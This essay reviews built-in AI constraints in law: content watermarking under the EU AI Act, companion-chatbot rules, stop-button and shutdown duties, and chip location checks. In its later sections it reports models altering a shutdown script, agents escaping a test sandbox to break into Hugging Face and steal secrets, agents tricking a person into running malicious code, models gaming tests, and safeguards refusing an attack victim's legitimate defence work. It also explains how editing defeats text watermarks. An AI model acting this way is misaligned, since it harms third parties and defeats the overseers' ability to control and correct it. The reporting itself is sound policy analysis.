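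In this example, the altered trucks produce almost nine-tenths of the NOx. Halving the emissions of every unaltered truck would lower the average by about 6%, while restoring the controls on one in ten altered trucks would lower it by about 9%. For pickups, at least, regulators would reduce NOx more by finding and repairing a small share of the altered trucks than by setting a much stricter standard for new ones.

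## Built-in constraints in AI law

Most AI laws require companies to assess risks, publish plans or report accidents. Others, like the emission rules for engines, require the product itself to do something. By December 2026, rules of this kind were in force for marking AI-generated content and for the behavior of companion chatbots. The European Union has passed a rule on stopping dangerous systems, but it does not apply yet. In the United States, a requirement for location checks on AI chips is still a bill.

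### Marks on generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video these systems produce. Software must be able to read the mark, and people who come across the content must have some way to check for it. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

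The argument for marking is that people can no longer reliably recognise synthetic content by looking at it. A platform that can read marks could label millions of uploads automatically, and a journalist could check a suspicious photograph in seconds.

According to guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July, the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, even if the system is free and open-source. A company that releases only an open-source model for others to build on is exempt. The guidelines also exempt source code, very short outputs such as captions, and light editing such as spellchecking. A student who uses a chatbot for homework has no duty to label the result, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark it.

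California and China have similar rules:

| | Content covered | What the provider must add | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio, video | A machine-readable mark, by any adequate technique | Source code and light editing |
| California | Images, audio, video | A hidden mark with the provider, system and time, plus a visible label if the user wants one | Text, and systems with a million or fewer monthly users |
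| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | A visible or audible label, plus data inside the file | The visible label, if the user accepts responsibility and the provider keeps a record |

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved the start date to August 2026. The act requires AI providers to offer a free detection tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day of a violation counts separately. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users any standard-format data they find about a file's origin.

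China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, already require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden data and to label the content as AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. WeChat, Douyin and other large services introduced labels when the rules began.

### How a watermark gets into text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally uses a random number to choose among them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation.

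Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The program draws two candidates for the next word, using the model's own probabilities. Both draws may give the same word.
2. From the key and the preceding words, it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
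3. It writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.
4. To check a text later, a detector recalculates the score of every word and adds them up.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the program writes "overcast" unless it draws "grey" twice, which gives "overcast" a 75% chance. In other sentences the scores will be reversed and "grey" will be favored. Over many sentences, each word still appears half the time.

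The winning words still score 1 more often than by chance. The two words have different scores half the time, and the one scoring 1 wins 75% of those contests. Both words score 1 a quarter of the time, and neither does in the remaining quarter. The chosen word therefore has a 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 chance of scoring 1, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text.

Across 200 such choices, unmarked text would score about 100 and marked text about 125. A detector that flags scores of 117 or more would catch about 89% of marked passages and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones by chance. With only 100 choices and the same rate of false alarms, it would catch about 58% of marked passages. Real systems run several rounds of contests for each word, which strengthens the signal, but short texts remain harder to check.

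The method also needs words that could reasonably have been different. Anthropic points out that a sentence naming Newton's *Principia* can only continue with "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words in which to embed the watermark. Watermarks are therefore weaker in mathematics, computer code and lists of facts than in essays.

Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, also describes an older "green list" method. Before each word, the program uses the key to sort the vocabulary into two lists, then makes words on the green list somewhat more likely. The detector counts green words. This method is easier to build, but it does alter the model's word choices.

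### Watermarks in images and data attached to files

An image has far more room for a mark. In a simple scheme, the key assigns a plus or a minus to each of a million pixels. The program then makes the plus pixels one step brighter and the minus pixels one step darker on a 256-step scale, a change nobody can see. The detector subtracts the average brightness of the minus pixels from that of the plus pixels. The two averages typically differ by about 0.1 in an ordinary photograph and by about 2 in a marked one. Modern systems train one neural network to add a subtler pattern and another to find it. Both are trained on cropped and compressed copies so that the mark survives such changes.

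Metadata, unlike a watermark, doesn't change the picture. The usual standard, C2PA, attaches a signed note to the file that can record which program made it and when. Anyone can check the signature without a secret key, and the signature becomes invalid if someone alters the note. A valid note is therefore much stronger evidence than a watermark's statistical score, and it can carry more information. But metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI notes that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove it, so the company puts both metadata and a watermark in its images.

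Text that someone copies from a chat window has no file to carry a note, so providers have to rely on the watermark.

### What editing does to a text mark

OpenAI published test results in October 2026 for its text watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with false alarms held to about 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. It found the mark in about 95% of passages twice that length, and in substantially fewer mathematics passages. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. Rewording or translating a text removes most of the signal.

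Even a modest edit can make the watermark much harder to detect because each word's score depends on its neighbours. In the simplified example, suppose a score depends on the word and the four before it. If an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The expected total score falls from 125 to about 106, and the detector catches only about 7% of passages instead of 89%. People usually edit some sentences heavily and leave others alone, which would preserve more of the watermark than random replacement.

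These rates limit what anyone can conclude from a positive result. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot. A detector that catches 80% of chatbot essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 80 chatbot essays and nine human ones. If the students who used the chatbot had each changed a quarter of the words and detection fell to 17%, the detector would flag 17 chatbot essays and still flag nine human ones, so about a third of the school's accusations would be false.

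Every company also has its own key, so checking a text can mean running it through several detectors. If ten detectors each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a human-written essay, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%. The EU's code of practice on marking addresses part of this problem. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a shared way to direct each query to the right detector, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media.

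### Compliance with Article 50 so far

The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. The guidelines define these four qualities but set no minimum score for them, whereas the European rule for speed assistance requires 90% accuracy by distance. The guidelines also state that a provider need not use a technique that nobody has developed yet. IPTC writes that no current technique has all four qualities.

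Companies can follow the voluntary code of practice, which asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Enforcement for these signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that have not signed will have to justify their own methods to the authorities, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains.

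Anthropic and OpenAI have complied in different ways. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all the listed Claude models watermark text worldwide, including models from before the deadline. On some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Anthropic says it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI is marking ChatGPT text only in the EU, and developers who build on its models have to switch the watermark on themselves (Southern (2026), *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Those developers may have their own duty under Article 50, and some probably won't realise it.

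Detection is the weakest part. Under the guidelines, marking content without an available detector does not satisfy the law, and people who may be exposed to the content must be able to check it. Both companies let anybody check images or files, but they open their text detectors only to approved organisations, such as researchers. OpenAI cites the risk of errors. An open detector would also let people revise a text until it passed, much as a gun maker can try another file when a printer refuses the first. These reasons are sensible, but ordinary readers still can't use the mark to check whether a chatbot wrote an article. Regulators will have to decide whether restricted access is enough.

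Most of the evidence contradicts critics who say that watermarks must make writing worse because they affect word choice. Google DeepMind put watermarked answers into part of its live Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). PPC Land reports that Meta worries instead that a growing number of labels will overwhelm people.

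The more serious objection is that a deceiver can use a model that adds no mark. The V-chip, which relied on broadcasters' own ratings, had a similar weakness. If people assume that unmarked content was made by humans, marking could help the deceiver. Marking seems most useful for the large volume of content that people make with popular products and do not try to disguise.

A much stricter European rule took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. To stay on the European market, a general image generator will probably need a filter that refuses such requests.

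### Conduct rules for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot imitates a friend or partner and remembers earlier conversations. Several American families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

New York requires the operator to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The operator must also have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

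In California, the operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. The operator can't run the chatbot without a procedure to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a referral for users who express such thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

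The reminder needs only a timer, which can run outside the model. Detecting a crisis is harder. Typically, a second program reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the user is at risk. If the probability is high enough, the service displays a helpline number, and it may also change the model's instructions or send the conversation to a more cautious model.

Most of the alarms will be false, as they would be with a breath test in every car. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 15 in every 10,000. Among 10,000 users, a detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 13 or 14 people at risk and flag about 100 who were not. But an unnecessary helpline number does far less harm than a car that won't start, so the operator can reasonably make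 the detector very sensitive.

Neither state has an official test that a chatbot must pass before release. California requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count will not include people the chatbot failed to refer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a test of short exchanges would miss this important weakness.

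Both laws exempt customer-service bots. California also exempts certain video game characters and simple voice assistants, and New York exempts products designed mainly for research or productivity. General chatbots are harder to classify. ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion, but many people use it as one, including a 16-year-old whose case is the subject of one of the best-known lawsuits. California's definition is more likely to cover general chatbots because it depends partly on whether the system can meet a user's social needs.

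The main objection to disclosure is that most users already know they are talking to a machine and become attached to it anyway. A notice every three hours may have as little effect as the short seat belt buzzer did. The case for the crisis procedure is stronger, because it responds to what the user says and offers something useful.

Europe's disclosure rule is broader but less demanding. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required nearly every AI system that talks directly to people to disclose that it is an AI by the first interaction, unless that is obvious. The Commission's guidelines apply the rule to AI companions and lifelike robotic pets. They also tell providers to design AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. Systems that police use to investigate crimes, such as an undercover chatbot, are exempt.

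### The power to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, as well as some safety functions in products such as medical devices. The person must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

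How to stop an AI system safely depends on what it does. An employer can switch off a program that ranks applicants and read the applications instead. A machine that is moving or treating a patient may need to finish or reverse an action before it stops, so its designers have to work out a safe state in advance.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, says the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. There is therefore no record of compliance yet. The amendment that postponed the duty also excluded machinery that falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own products, while an outside body will check some biometric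 systems and many of the products that have their own safety rules.

Supporters argue that a faulty system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone corrects it. But a stop button works only if somebody notices the fault, and an official who approves 200 recommendations a day will seldom have time to question one. The Act itself refers to the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

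California's legislature tried to impose a more drastic duty on developers of the largest AI models when it passed SB 1047 in 2024. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown would have had to cover training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down customers' work, and outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance each year.

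The developer of a hosted model could shut it down by stopping the servers and canceling the access keys, but the model has to be unable to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some OpenAI models altered a script that was about to shut them down so that they could finish a task.

The bill's supporters wanted developers to be able to shut a model down as a last resort if it began to cause a disaster. Opponents feared that this would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls, which addressed the objection but left out the copies that would be hardest to stop. A shutdown could also disrupt hospitals or power companies that relied on the model, so the bill required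 developers to take that risk into account.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. The law California passed a year later requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

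### Location checks in exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

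The most technical option measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the message can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km and can't be in mainland China.

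A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network delay can make a nearby chip look distant. It can justify inspecting the site but is a poor reason to disable the chip automatically. The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer from a different machine.

The Chip Security Act may not require anything new to be built into chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. Periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would count as a mechanism, so the department could choose inspections alone and require no change to the chip. Rehman sensibly adds that inspections should be unannounced,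 because a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence.

The requirement applies to chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Someone who buys chips there and smuggles them out could avoid the check, unless manufacturers build it into every chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, and nothing was in writing. But Foster's account is easier to believe because Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays.

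Foreign customers may distrust chips that report to an American server, which is a better objection than infeasibility. Nvidia has argued that such built-in controls would give hackers a target, and Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about possible tracking and shutdown features in its chips. The Clipper chip faced the same suspicion abroad. A location check is less intrusive than a spare decryption key because it need not reveal what the chip is computing, but buyers would have to trust that it does nothing else.

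Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, which committee members want to include in the defence package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Even if the Act passes with that package, the Commerce Department will have to decide whether the check should be built into the chip or done by an inspector.

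## Where AI resembles these machines and where it does not

A location check can be built into a chip, but most other AI duties apply to a model or to the service around it. Where a constraint is placed determines who can later change or remove it.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and chips

When it comes to enforcing constraints, a hosted model is closer to a telephone exchange than to a car, because it runs on its provider's computers. The provider can watch for misuse, tighten a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model within a day, and customers can't disconnect the constraints. Carmakers had no such control over the seat belt interlocks they had already sold in 1974.

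Once developers release an open-weight model, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users, add improved safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. Some safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, remain in the downloaded model, but research finds that people who have the weights can often reverse them easily.

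Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' data to anyone. Users value the permanence that worries regulators, because no provider can change or withdraw the model.

Chips are easier to count than files because someone has to manufacture and ship them. A constraint built into a chip might limit where or how much a customer computes, but it can do little about what a chatbot tells a teenager, because little information about the purpose of a calculation is available at the level of the chip.

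| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the constraint afterwards | The provider | Anyone with a copy | The buyer, subject to inspection |
| What it can respond to | Requests, answers and accounts | Requests and answers, if the user leaves it in place | Location and perhaps the amount of computing |
| Main way to avoid it | Switch to another model | Remove it | Smuggle or rent chips without it |
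| Closest older machine | Telephone exchange | 3D printer with replaceable firmware | Truck with a speed limiter |

### A head start of two to seven months

If a law constrained only the leading hosted models, people who disliked the constraint could switch as soon as an open-weight model was good enough. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by counting the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching an open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

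By 3 December the lag for Kimi had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. The lag at release is more useful here because it measures how long closed models were the only ones at that level.

General scores can hide differences in dangerous skills. For cyberattacks, AISI put open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released during most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a collection of such estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives six to seven months for October 2026. These estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, did best among the open-weight models in AISI's tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

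Based on these figures, a constraint on the leading hosted models could work by itself for roughly two to seven months before people could download a model with the same abilities. Legislators rarely move that fast. The EU gave older AI systems four extra months just to start marking their output. A law written in response to a new ability would usually take effect too late, so the duty would have to exist beforehand, in terms general enough for providers to apply as soon as the ability appeared.

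A few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, for instance by strengthening their computer security before attackers get an equally capable model without the same safeguards. Computer game publishers benefit from a similar delay.

Switching takes some effort, though less than it used to. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Someone without suitable hardware can pay a company to run an open-weight model. In the British tests, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

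After those months, a mandate's effect depends on whom it is meant to constrain. Few people will change chatbots to avoid a watermark or a helpline number, so those rules can keep working. Criminals who want help breaking into computers have a strong reason to switch, and the release of one capable model can supply all of them, as the darknet argument predicts for films.

### Writing a test for a chatbot

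A refrigerator door has to open with a push of 15 pounds, which anyone can check with a spring gauge. A few AI duties, such as showing a timed reminder, are nearly as simple to check. But no instrument measures whether an answer encourages self-harm, or whether it helps an attacker more than a defender. Someone has to judge that, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 judged boats, though they had no criteria to apply.

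A test also has to count false refusals. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The company said it could not use leading commercial models in its response because their safeguards blocked it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Those safeguards would have scored well on a test that counted only refusals of dangerous requests, even though they had blocked the victim of an attack.

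Passing a test also proves less for a chatbot than for a lighter. If a model gives no harmful answer in 1,000 trials, testers can be fairly confident only that its true failure rate is below 0.3%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of giving no harmful answers. A service that receives a million similar requests a day might therefore still give up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. That estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use, but some users deliberately search for requests that the testers missed.

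Hosted models are also harder to regulate because providers can easily update them. Regulators can approve a refrigerator design once, but an AI provider may change its model or filters the week after a test. Regulators would need to repeat the test after important changes or spot-check the service as it runs.

There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an article on a personal website, describes work by the British institute as showing that a model can recognise the structure of a test and take an easier route through it. That is cheating on the task, a weaker finding than a model behaving well under test and badly elsewhere, but it makes a good result somewhat less reassuring. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect the emissions test, whereas a model might learn to detect tests from training that rewards high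 scores, without anybody intending it.

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to check what a model does in ordinary use. The provider of a hosted model can do this from its own records, but outsiders need the provider's cooperation. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking anyone, but their results apply only to the version they tested, and other people may be running altered versions.

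### A product that can defeat its own constraint

In all the older cases, a person had to defeat the constraint, either by tying down a safety guard or by writing a defeat device. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and operate other computers to complete a task, can sometimes defeat a constraint without a person's help.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them in an environment without direct internet access. They escaped through a weakness in software the environment relied on. According to details from OpenAI's technical report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security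 monitoring tool.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta has also said its models hacked real systems before release. In August the British institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

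These incidents happened in tests, and nobody has published how many comparable tests passed without trouble, so we can't infer from them how often agents will do this in ordinary use. A search for the easiest way to complete a task would be enough to explain what the agents did, so the incidents also don't show that the agents had a lasting wish to escape. But the harm to Hugging Face was real, and it happened before the product went on sale.

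A separate computer that controls an agent's network access resembles the steamboats' locked valve, which the crew couldn't adjust, as long as the agent can't obtain the computer's credentials. A refusal that a developer trains into a model resembles the valve less, because it is part of the model it is supposed to constrain. OpenAI's stolen secrets suggest that keeping the control separate from the agent is harder than it sounds.

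The other difficulty is deciding when the duty begins. American vehicle standards mostly don't cover a prototype on a test bench, which is reasonable because the prototype stays there. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Officials may treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. If they are right, the law has a gap that mattered much less for cars.

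### A few companies and millions of copies

Telephone companies were easy to regulate partly because there were so few of them, and the top of the AI industry is similarly concentrated. A handful of laboratories train the strongest models. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced ones.

The resemblance is weaker for open-weight models. The best one is Chinese, and by Raschka's measure it was about three months ahead of the best American one in early December. An American law that stopped every American company from releasing weights would leave that model available to download. American export rules on encryption had the same weakness in the 1990s. Once people have downloaded a model, regulators face millions of computer owners, the group that defeated copy protection.

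Officials start with the companies they can reach. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. Starting with closed models is sensible because they are the most capable, but it leaves out the open models that a determined attacker would switch to.

The strongest argument for treating AI like a telephone network is that even foreign laboratories need chips. This argument applies better to training a new frontier model, which takes enormous numbers of chips, than to running an old one. A location check on next year's chips won't affect a model that somebody has already downloaded to a home computer.

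### Steamboats and SB 1047

Several people have already used the history of technology to advise on AI law, and they reach very different conclusions.

Some legal critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, compare it with the Steamboat Act of 1838. In their account, the 1838 Act failed because it left each inspector to decide what was safe. Congress did better in 1852 with detailed standards, and better still in 1871 with a central inspection service. SB 1047 also left technical details to a state agency and a board, so the critics conclude it risked repeating the mistake of 1838. They want precise requirements, a central regulator, and rules for how people use AI as well as for how companies build it.

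The steamboat record gives this some support, since the 1852 law seems to have reduced explosions and the 1838 law apparently did not. But the 1838 law left details to scattered local inspectors, while the 1852 law delegated them to supervising inspectors who wrote common rules, so leaving details to an agency was not the problem. Precise requirements did not always work either, since the one for fusible metal led officials to promote the unreliable Evans guard. Precise rules seem to help when somebody has already shown how to measure what they require.

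The critics also cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as a warning against making strict rules too early. The Act set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each vehicle. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the Act still applied when much lighter cars arrived, and the flag requirement lasted until 1896. It's hard for legislators to follow both this warning and the advice to be more precise, unless they wait for evidence before writing precise rules.

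Critics' most convincing objection to SB 1047 rests on its cost threshold, not on history. The bill would have covered a new model only if its training exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost of $100 million. One projection had the cost of the required computing falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so the bill would soon have stopped covering new models that were equally powerful.

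### Four technologies and three possible futures

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It draws a different lesson for each of three possible futures:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical things that governments can monitor, then an international body like the one for nuclear energy might suit it.
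- If the risks are small, private groups could set most of the standards, as they did for the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, aggressive controls may fail as they did for encryption. Governments might do better to build agreement among researchers, as biologists did in 1975 when they set conditions for resuming risky work on DNA.

Making the advice conditional is a strength because it identifies the facts that would settle which comparison fits. In 2026, however, the first and third futures have both partly arrived. Training the strongest model takes huge resources, but a few months later anyone can download a similar one.

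Vermeer also warns policymakers against relying on control of things that aren't physical, such as software or model weights. The history of encryption supports this warning for weights that a developer wants to publish. It is less relevant to a company that wants to keep its weights secret, since that company and the regulator want the same thing, whereas the programmer who gave PGP away wanted it to spread.

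By the study's own account, these four cases were chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differ from one another. The study is therefore useful for checking popular comparisons, but most of its evidence concerns treaties, standards and research norms. Key escrow is its only close example of a constraint built into a product.

### Elevators and the case for old law

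Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone, because people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that soon go out of date or protect established companies. General law is usually enough. For example, a developer that learns its chatbot is spreading a false accusation and does nothing can already face a defamation claim, and courts have several ways to assign blame for an accident when nobody can identify the exact fault.

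The elevator is one of the article's main cautionary tales. In 1854, Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that stopped the platform if the rope broke, but the public remained nervous, and legislatures passed many detailed rules. Some look silly now. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning.

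But a footnote in Dickinson's article also mentions laws that required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are built-in constraints. The article offers no evidence that these laws did harm. Like the refrigerator latch rule, they may well be mandates that people stopped noticing. Dickinson concedes that unwise safety standards are not the main danger, and worries more that industries will capture the lawmaking process and that old rules will lock in old designs.

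Other mandates support that worry. Federal law on seat belt buzzers and California's microstamping law both held back newer designs, and the steamboat rules favoured the owner of one patent. The case for relying on lawsuits is weaker. Few victims of boiler explosions sued, even though the 1838 Act made negligence easier to prove. Lawsuits could work well against the provider of a hosted model, who is easy to find and can correct the fault, but much less well against a stranger who has altered a downloaded copy.

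### Picking the analogy to fit the conclusion

The steamboat critics and Dickinson both argue from nineteenth-century machines with compulsory safety devices, but the critics want more detailed law and Dickinson wants less. This strengthens the objection that a few chosen analogies can support almost any conclusion. If a writer knows twenty cases and only five support a view, there are still ten ways to choose three that all support it.

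The objection applies equally to seat belts, V-chips and Clipper. History is still useful, but a similar story is weak evidence unless the writer names the feature the two cases share and looks for cases with that feature that ended differently. For example, the steamboat guard and the seat belt interlock suggest that a constraint fails when its user can permanently disable it. Diesel pickups are a counterexample, because their owners could remove the emission controls and roughly 85% apparently didn't. So the ability to remove a constraint can't be the whole explanation, and the user's motive has to be part of it.

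Direct comparisons between AI systems would be better evidence than any of these analogies. One is already possible, because OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU but not elsewhere. If European users moved to unmarked models noticeably faster than other users, the difference would be a first measurement of how many people a marking rule drives away.
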